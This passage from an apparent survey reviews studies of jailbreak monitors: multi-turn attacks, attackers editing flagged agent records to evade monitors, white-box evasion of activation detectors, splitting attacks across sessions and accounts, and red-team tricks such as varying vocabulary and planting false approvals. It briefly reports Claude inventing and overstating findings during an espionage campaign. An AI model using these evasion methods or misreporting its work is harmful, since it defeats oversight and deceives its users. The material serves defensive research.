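In the experiments, one language model played the attacker, using one of 13 strategies on one of ten topics. A second model replied and labelled its own replies as harmless or jailbroken. Three people checked a tenth of the attacks from three of the six test sets and agreed with the models' labels 95.5% of the time on average. Two test sets instead used attack messages written by people, along with harmless conversations from WildChat. Each source of attacks has one version in which the second model could refuse as usual and another in which its instructions made it comply with the final request, leaving the monitor as the only defence.

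The attacker saw the conversation so far and adapted to the model's answers. But Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations first and then tested every monitor and threshold on the same set. The attacker was therefore never blocked and never saw a score, so it had no reason to disguise anything from Conf-Guard in particular.

The table gives the results when each monitor could refuse up to 5% of harmless conversations. For each test set, Zhang and colleagues used separate data to choose the best version of Conf-Guard. The last column gives the γ corresponding to that version's setting.

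| Source of attacks | Model's behaviour | Attacks that succeeded, Conf-Guard | Attacks that succeeded, best existing classifier | Share that Conf-Guard guaranteed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Always complies at the end | 47.2% | 56.2% | 44.5% |
| People | Can refuse | 19.8% | 31.4% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Always complies at the end | 12.5% | 13.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Can refuse | 10.1% | 9.6% | 73.5% |
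| GPT-4.1 | Always complies at the end | 3.4% | 3.8% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Can refuse | 3.8% | 5.8% | 95.0% |

The guarantee was strong only for generated attacks. For attacks written by people, an operator who accepted 5% false refusals could guarantee to stop only about half. In the first row, allowing 15% false refusals would have reduced the attack success rate to 19.1%, and allowing 1% would have raised it to 75.3%. These rates are imprecise because, with only 89 harmless conversations in that test, the 5% limit allowed four false refusals and the 1% limit allowed none.

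Conf-Guard's advantage over the best existing classifier was small on most of the generated attacks. In the third row, it was one attack out of 208. The method's main contribution is a way of setting the threshold that works with any score.

The score in most of these tests also depended on much less of the conversation than the description suggests. It combined a classifier's output with a measure of how far the latest reply was from the nearest harmless replies in a reference set. Most of the classifiers used only the current turn. Since one low score ends the conversation, such a monitor works like the maximum rule in the earlier comparison and can easily miss a request split across several turns.

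Giving a monitor more of the conversation did not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 by itself, with and without the earlier turns. It let through more attacks with the earlier turns in five of the six tests. In the third row's test, the share it let through was 73.1% with them and 47.6% without.

### Editing attacks that a monitor had caught

An attacker who knows why a monitor flagged them is much more likely to avoid being flagged again. Pramod and colleagues studied this using stored records of AI agents' activity. In some records, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, a hostile instruction had reached the agent through a tool, for example in an email. The monitors were language models that read the record up to the current message and scored it for suspicion from 1 to 10.

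For each kind of attack, Pramod and colleagues took 40 records that the monitor had flagged and had a language model edit each one up to five times. After each failed edit, they told the model which message had triggered the alarm and what reason the monitor had given. An edit counted as an escape only if the harm was still there and the monitor missed it in at least two of three runs.

| What the monitor rated | Alarm threshold | Planted instructions that escaped | Split requests that escaped |
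|---|---|---|---|
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 5 | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| The agent's latest action | 5 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| The agent's latest action | Set for 10% false positives | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Every success came in the first two rounds, so more attempts didn't help. The edits rarely removed the harm, which survived in 87 to 91% of attempts on planted instructions and 97 to 100% of attempts on split requests. So in most failures, the attack was intact but the monitor still detected it. In an earlier pilot, Pramod and colleagues let the model rewrite whole records freely, and the harm disappeared 30 to 60% of the time.

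These escape rates probably understate what a live attacker could do. For split requests, the editing model could change only the agent's descriptions of its own work. It could not change the user's requests or the agent's actions, and the monitor in the last two rows rates those actions. A live attacker could ask for something different, see what the agent did and try again. Pramod and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence about a constrained attack, not an estimate of how often live attackers would escape. The editing model had also written the records, and another model might find different disguises.

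The test let the attacker rewrite the agent's messages, which a real user can't do. The samples were also small, so even with no escapes in 40 records, the true escape rate could be as high as about 7%. For planted instructions, the threshold in the last row was 1.2, close to the bottom of the scale, so an edit could escape only if almost every message looked entirely innocent.

Pramod and colleagues contrast their result with two studies in which the attacker was an AI agent that chose its own actions. In one, the monitor missed 20 of 40 attacks in all ten trials of each. In the other, the agent spread its work over several code submissions, and at least 65% of attacks escaped detection. An agent has more control over its actions than a user has over a chatbot's replies, so a live user would probably do worse than these agents but better than the editing model.

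The timing of the alarms gives another reason to expect this. At a 10% false positive rate, the main monitors caught 78 to 96% of split attacks. But only 17 to 50% of attacks had their first alarm between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. Most of the other first alarms came before that commitment. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early alarms, and 18 were responses to preparation, such as collecting information about a target. An attacker who planned the conversation from the start might prepare in a less revealing way, which the editing model had no opportunity to do.

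### An attacker with full access

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called MTK against an attacker with white-box access to both the model and the detector. MTK tracks the trajectory of a single prompt through the model's layers, rather than that of a conversation over several turns. Each layer is one stage of the model's processing and produces its own activations.

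At every layer, MTK sorts 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half harmful, by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts in that list. If the five closest prompts are harmful and the sixth is harmless, the first of those positions is 6. For a harmless new prompt, harmless reference prompts should stay near the top of the list at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to move between harmful and harmless neighbours. A program trained on the sequences of layer-by-layer averages from harmless prompts flags unusual sequences.

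Zhang and colleagues built an attack that automatically searched for text to add to a harmful request so that the model would comply and its activations would look harmless. A weight set the balance between these two goals. They built a separate version for each of five detectors and set the detectors' thresholds to give about 5% false positives.

| Detector | Jailbreaks that worked, Llama 2 | Attacks detected, Llama 2 | Worked undetected, Llama 2 | Worked undetected, Vicuna |
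|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 13% |

The first row is relevant to Kulkarni's argument that attackers can't control a model's activations. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations match a direction associated with refusal. An attacker with full access changed the activations to avoid 96% of detections, and 81% of the jailbreaks still worked. Users of a hosted chatbot don't have that access, but the result shows that text that changes a model's behaviour can also hide the change from a monitor.

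MTK did much better, perhaps because it compares the prompt with many others at every layer. However, it relies on positions in a sorted list, which change in jumps, so the attacker couldn't calculate how a small change to the text would affect them. The attacker had to aim for a substitute, such as moving the activations closer to those of harmless prompts and further from those of harmful ones.

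The substitutes seem to have been poor guides. In one of the three versions of the attack on MTK, the detector caught every attempt even when evasion was given 30% or more of the weight, which left almost no working jailbreaks. This suggests that the attack method was weak. A search that used the detector's own score after each attempt, like the one Nasr and colleagues ran against text detectors, would not need a substitute.

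Another version shows more clearly that disguising a jailbreak makes it less likely to work. With 90% of the weight on evasion, MTK detected 29% of attempts, but only 21% of the jailbreaks worked. With 10% of the weight on evasion, MTK detected 80% and 62% worked. Across all versions and weights on Llama 2, no more than 19% of attempts worked undetected.

That share is less certain than it looks. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as

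jailbreak success rate × (1 − detection rate)

This is correct if MTK detects successful and failed jailbreaks equally often, or if the detection rate was calculated only from successful ones. Otherwise, the true share for MTK on Llama 2 could be from 0 to 24%, because 24% of attacks went undetected. The samples may also have been small. Of the 19 detection rates below 100% across versions and weights, 16 match results possible in a test of 21 attacks, such as 16/21 = 76% and 20/21 = 95%.

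### How strong the attackers were

The next table compares the attackers in these studies with those that TurnGate and Kulkarni's monitor faced.

| Study | Knowledge of the monitor | Feedback | Tries | Did the harmful result survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conf-Guard, Zhang and colleagues | None | The model's replies, with no monitor running | One conversation per attack | Yes, in 3 to 47% of attacks at up to 5% false refusals |
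| TurnGate, Shen and colleagues | No attack designed for it | Replies and blocks | Up to five rounds of five | Yes, for just under 68% of goals |
| Stored agent records, Pramod and colleagues | The monitor's reasons for its alarms | Place and reason of the last alarm | Up to five edits | Yes, in at most 5 of 40 records |
| MTK, Zhang and colleagues | Full | The model's internals and a substitute for the detector's measure | 1,000 rounds of optimisation | Yes, in at most 19% of attempts on Llama 2 |
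| Simulated suppression, Kulkarni | No attacker | None | None | Not tested |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the monitors because the tests used different kinds of attackers. The attacker with the most knowledge faced a detector of single prompts, and the attackers who held live conversations knew the least. TurnGate looks worst partly because its attacker could learn from each time it was blocked and start again.

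Only Pramod and colleagues varied one of the three disguises on purpose. Their harder set of split attacks interleaved harmless requests with the harmful ones. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points for every monitor with a usable threshold, and AUROC fell by no more than 0.012. A few unrelated requests evidently make these monitors only slightly less accurate. But the requests were random and their frequency never changed, so the test doesn't measure how far recall would fall if an attacker added more or chose them better.

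The attacker in the Conf-Guard experiments could also send harmless messages when its strategy called for them, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary how many it sent or compare attacks with and without them. None of the five studies changed the order or timing of turns to remove a pattern. Evidence is therefore still missing on attackers who pad, interleave or randomise a live conversation to mislead a trajectory monitor.

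### What an adequate test needs

An adequate test would run the attack on a live model with the monitor switched on. The attacker should know how the monitor works and be free to write every message. Weaker attackers are also worth testing, such as some who see only when they are blocked and others who get no sign that the monitor has flagged them. Comparing the results would show how much secrecy and silent flagging contribute to the defense.

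The test also has to measure how much the disguise hinders the attacker. This takes four sets of conversations, because the plain and disguised attacks must each be run with the monitor on and off. The table applies this to the invented padding example from the earlier cost model, in which recall fell from 80% to 50%.

| Attack | Success with the monitor off | Success with the monitor on |
|---|---|---|
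| Plain | 30% | 6% |
| Disguised | 10% | 5% |

A researcher who measured only recall would conclude that the padding had worked, although it left the attacker slightly worse off. About 40 attacks of each kind would usually be enough to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 50%, but distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 5% one with the same reliability would take about 8,000 of each kind.

A conversation should count as a successful attack only if the attacker obtained the harmful result before the monitor intervened. Researchers should count these cases directly instead of multiplying the average rate of harmful results by the average rate of evasion. Judges who don't know whether the attack was disguised should decide whether the result is still useful, since a disguise can make an answer's content worse even when its form is unchanged.

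Padding, interleaving and randomisation need separate tests because each affects different scoring rules. Each test should compare harmless turns chosen by the attacker with the same number of randomly chosen ones. The difference would show how much the attacker's choices help the disguise, apart from the effect of a longer conversation. Testers should add harmless material in steps until the monitor fails, the attack stops working or the conversation exceeds the service's length limit.

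The harmless comparison conversations should be real, cover similar subjects and be as long as the padded attacks. There must also be enough of them to test whether a monitor meets the false positive rate an operator could accept. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a monitor would have to process about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false positive. Several current monitors would fail at much less strict limits. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the false positive limit from 10% to 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold.

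Researchers should set the monitor's threshold before the test and report the attacker's success rate after different numbers of messages, attempts and hours, so that readers can see whether the rate has levelled off or would keep rising with a larger budget. The operator should then retrain the monitor on the attacks that got through and let the attacker try again, because attackers can respond to the latest update of a deployed monitor.

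## Whether attackers move to other sessions and accounts

A monitor that passed such a test would still cover only the conversations it can access. If an operator watches each conversation as a whole, an attacker can spread the work over several. Moving an attack to a place or form that the monitor does not cover is called displacement. The attack might move to a new session, another account, a weaker model or a different company's model.

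If the turns of an attack are independent, the evidence adds up to the same total whether the attacker uses one conversation or splits the turns across ten. But a monitor limited to one conversation gets only part of that total, and the operator has to work out which conversations belong together to recover the rest. A million conversations make about 500 billion pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in a billion looked connected, there would be about 500 false matches.

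### A campaign divided into ordinary tasks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. It tracked the overall plan and combined the results from many sessions, so Claude worked on each task without the wider context. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

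Anthropic attributes the detection to the attack's sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes this as joining evidence from separate sessions. In its own account, Anthropic doesn't explain how the investigators connected the sessions. A slower attacker might not have been detected, and even this one had time to launch its campaign before it was.

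### Which attacks need which observation scope

Li and colleagues sort multi-turn attacks into four types by how the attacker organises them. The table gives the observation scope for each type, using the museum's riddle as an example.

| Type of attack | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating dialogue | A seaside story leads up to the question | The whole session |
| Refined strategy | The visitor changes approach after each refusal | Usually the whole session, sometimes one turn |
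| Branching | The visitor returns to an earlier point and tries several continuations | All the related branches |
| Session splitting | The visitor asks each question in a separate session | All the related sessions |

An attack can belong to several types at once, and the monitor then needs a scope wide enough for all of them. TurnGate's live attacker, for example, both changed its approach and went back to try other routes. A monitor that treated each route as a separate conversation would miss that they were all part of one search.

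Trajectory monitors with access to one session are therefore best suited to the first two types. Li and colleagues tested only those two. They found no implementations of branching or splitting suitable for controlled tests, so they based their conclusions about them on an analysis of how the attacks work.

### Joining the sessions of one account

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task across turns or sessions. They used two objectives, one involving phishing and the other an improvised weapon, that an expert had broken into steps. They sent the steps to nine models in a single message, over several turns of one session, or in separate sessions. They made 360 attempts with each method and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of the items on a checklist.

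The success rate was 18.7% for a single message, 26% for one session and 37.4% for separate sessions. The models refused less often when the steps were in separate sessions, so an attacker may have a reason to split the work even without a monitor to evade. However, splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models. Counting half a checklist as success is also generous if an attacker needs all the parts to work together.

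Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps a record of what each account has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the chatbot's replies and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The account's record after m sessions is

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₘ

where vⱼ is the list of marks for session j, and OR gives 1 if a component was present in any session. If the museum's three clues came from separate sessions, their marks would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the record would be (1, 1, 1). Magnet flags an account when its record contains a set share of the components for any one attack.

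The table compares Magnet with two other monitors that use the same language model. The last column shows false alarms inferred from the published percentages, which are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories.

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 3 of 168 |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 7 of 168 |
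| Magnet | 75.0% | 6 of 168 |

Most of the improvement came from joining the sessions. Magnet's more elaborate record caught only five more attacks than the simpler method of selecting 20 messages. But Magnet's recall fell less when the attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, it fell from 73% to 66%, while the simpler method's recall fell from 59% to 43%.

Adding harmless sessions had little effect on any of the three monitors. Under Magnet's formula, a harmless session can't remove a mark. But marks never expire either, so an innocent customer's record can only grow. Someone who used the service for years might eventually collect enough components by accident, just as a long innocent conversation eventually reaches any limit on a running total. Isak and Dressman did not report false alarms for accounts with histories that long.

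Magnet also requires experts to list the attack in advance. The tests kept every attack under a single user ID, but an attacker who split an attack across several accounts would leave only part of it in each account's record. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address, but leave this to future work.

### Joining requests across accounts

Brown and colleagues tested attacks that use several accounts. Each account received only one narrow task, not the overall goal. The goals were difficult cybersecurity exercises that the researchers treated as forbidden, as a stand-in for real misuse.

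A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught nearly every attack split up within a single conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts. Attackers using several accounts could also complete more than twice as many actions before the monitor raised an alarm.

Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts. It works in four steps:

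1. The monitor receives the requests and agent actions from all accounts as one stream.
2. A standard monitor gives each one a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
3. An embedding model converts the request and its context into a vector, and the monitor adds it to a group of similar ones.
4. If there is enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious entries in the group together and decides whether to refuse the current request.

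In the third step, the monitor finds the nearest group by calculating

j* = the j for which ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ is largest

where e is the new vector and cⱼ is the centre of group j. If even the largest product is below a set limit, the request starts a new group. Comparing each request with the centres of the groups is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, so the monitor can work while the attack is still in progress.

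A request can trigger the fourth step if it is suspicious in itself, though not enough for an outright refusal. The step can also be triggered if the k highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold and each is above a minimum. For example, if k is 3 and the threshold is 1.0, three requests that each score 0.4 would add up to 1.2 and trigger a review, even if they came from three accounts and none looked serious alone.

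As with a running total, harmless requests can't lower this sum, but a large volume of them makes it harder to set a useful threshold.

### How much the grouping helped

Brown and colleagues inserted 50 distributed attacks into harmless traffic from coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with different traffic. They counted an attack as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

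| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Grouping | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The fairest comparison is in the third and fourth rows, where both monitors have the same false positive rate. Grouping raised recall from 55% to 65.8%. The gain is about five attacks out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. In the last two rows, where both monitors detect 85% of attacks, the standard monitor interrupted about twice as many harmless conversations as the grouping monitor.

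Attacks are probably much rarer on a real service than in this test. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of grouping shrinks as the volume of harmless traffic grows very large, so the gain could be smaller in practice.

They also report that grouping catches attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison at 100 to 1, the 99th percentile of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. But they count a missed attack's full length as its detection time, and the two monitors missed about 32% and 15% of attacks, so the slowest 1% were probably attacks that the monitors never caught. The improvement may reflect which attacks each monitor missed more than how quickly it caught the others.

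### Six attackers with full access

Six red-teamers, who also co-wrote the paper, spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had white-box access, including the suspicion scores and the group each request was assigned to. They could also clear the monitor's memory and start again, which a real attacker couldn't do.

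The exercise revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could disguise related tasks by using different names and vocabulary, which led the embedding model to place them in separate groups and delayed the review. Brown and colleagues addressed this by comparing each request with several nearby groups instead of one. The monitor also kept ambiguous examples in its memory for too long, which caused many false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and passed only the most suspicious entries to the reviewing model.

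The red-teamers used four broad strategies. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they planted false approvals in the conversation to mislead the reviewing model, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The red-teamers also spread work over several accounts and presented an ordinary jailbreak as routine programming, but Brown and colleagues give no comparable totals for these two strategies. Nor do they report how many tasks the red team completed without detection. The exercise helped the researchers improve the monitor, but it doesn't establish how often the final version would stop an attacker who knew how it worked.

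### Evidence that grew across sessions but not within one

The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. As a single conversation grew, the flagging rate rose between the first 2,000 tokens and roughly 8,000, then stopped rising. The pattern was the same for distributed attacks and ordinary jailbreaks.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for distributed attacks and were surprised that it also helped with jailbreaks. They attribute this to attackers reusing variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts. An attempt that may look ambiguous on its own is easier to recognise alongside similar ones. Moving to a new session therefore hides an attacker's history only if the monitor has no access to the old session.

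The design of the monitor may have produced part of this pattern. The reviewing model is instructed to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than the same activity in several sessions. It also receives shortened transcripts, so it may have lacked the earlier parts of a long conversation. The red-teamers chose when to continue a conversation and when to start another, so conversations of different lengths probably contained different kinds of attack.

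A monitor designed to track one conversation's trajectory might keep gaining evidence after 8,000 tokens, so the result is weaker evidence that tracking a long conversation is useless than that connecting sessions is useful.

### What moving costs the attacker

The most obvious cost of moving is new accounts, which can matter more than the attempts in the earlier cost model. But some attackers have many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba who used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for other models. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool. An individual seeking a single answer would find this much harder to arrange.

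Splitting a task also removes context that the attack may need. Brown and colleagues' distributed attack solved 37 to 40% of ten hard exercises when a weak model coordinated the work. An attack that kept the work in one conversation, also with a weak coordinator, solved 64% of a similar set of 12. Dividing the work among twice as many helpers reduced the distributed attack's success rate from 37% to 20%. The samples are small, but they suggest that dividing a task too finely can make the attack less likely to succeed.

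A stronger coordinator largely avoided the problem and solved 90 to 100% of the exercises with helpers, but it had already solved 90% without them. An attacker with a coordinator that good has little need for the monitored model.

Some attacks depend on context more than others. As with reordering, losing context would weaken Crescendo far more than the museum visitor's separate questions. Splitting an attack across sessions is therefore a workable alternative for requests that divide into independent pieces, but not for every attack a trajectory monitor might stop.

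Splitting an attack also requires someone to plan the pieces, make each one look ordinary and check the results. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it gave them. Such errors are especially harmful in a split attack because one wrong piece can ruin the combined result.

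Finally, avoiding repetition takes extra work. Software can easily generate hundreds of similar requests, but a grouping monitor can use that similarity to connect them. To prevent this, an attacker has to vary every request enough that the embedding model treats them as unrelated, while still getting useful answers.

### What wider monitoring costs the defender

Wider monitoring can also cause false alarms based on other people's behavior. In Brown and colleagues' system, the monitor may refuse a person's request partly because of what strangers have asked. A security professional testing a company's own network may use much the same language as an attacker, so the system could group the two together. According to the reviewing model's instructions, its policy may block legitimate defensive work. The professional would also have trouble contesting a refusal, since the evidence would include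 other people's conversations.

The computation required seems manageable. About 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor, because only a few reached the reviewing model. Memory use grew in proportion to the number of groups. Magnet instead uses a language model to examine every session, although that analysis need not delay the chatbot's replies.

Privacy may be the greater obstacle. To connect conversations, an operator must keep records of them and compare people who have no known relationship. Linking accounts by payment method or internet address uses more personal information and can connect innocent people who share a computer or a network. Keeping embeddings and scores without the text would expose less, but Brown and colleagues' reviewing model needs the text to judge whether the requests form an attack.

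Some services promise not to retain customers' conversations. Anthropic describes a platform that used one to hide the content of its requests while giving biologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Some of the work could have made a virus more dangerous, though Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic concludes that safe access to such capabilities requires checking who the users are and retaining enough data to identify misuse. Retaining data would help investigators but remove a protection that legitimate customers may have good reasons to want.

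### Weaker models and other providers

After Anthropic banned accounts associated with the same platform in May 2026, the operator regained access within days. The platform's developers also built a system that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic's safeguards still blocked those requests on its own service, but the researchers could seek the answers elsewhere.

Pushing an attacker elsewhere can still help the defender if the alternative is less useful to the attacker. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning bird flu experiments. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help, much less than a stronger model could have. This estimate is the company's own, and its reports can cover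 only the activity it detected.

Attackers blocked on one model can sometimes switch to another that is not much worse. Anthropic reports that employees of the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after safeguards interfered. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

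Attackers can also use several models for different parts of one task. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that was more willing to help. The capable model did the difficult but harmless parts, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful parts. In one test, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Success generally rose as either model became more capable.

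Jones and colleagues did not have to break the capable model's safeguards, because it never received a harmful request. Its provider could link every session and account and still see only the harmless part of the work. Companies can share what they learn, as Anthropic did with other affected AI developers after investigating the biology platform. But an attacker can do the rest of the work with a downloadable model on a private computer, where no company has a record of it.
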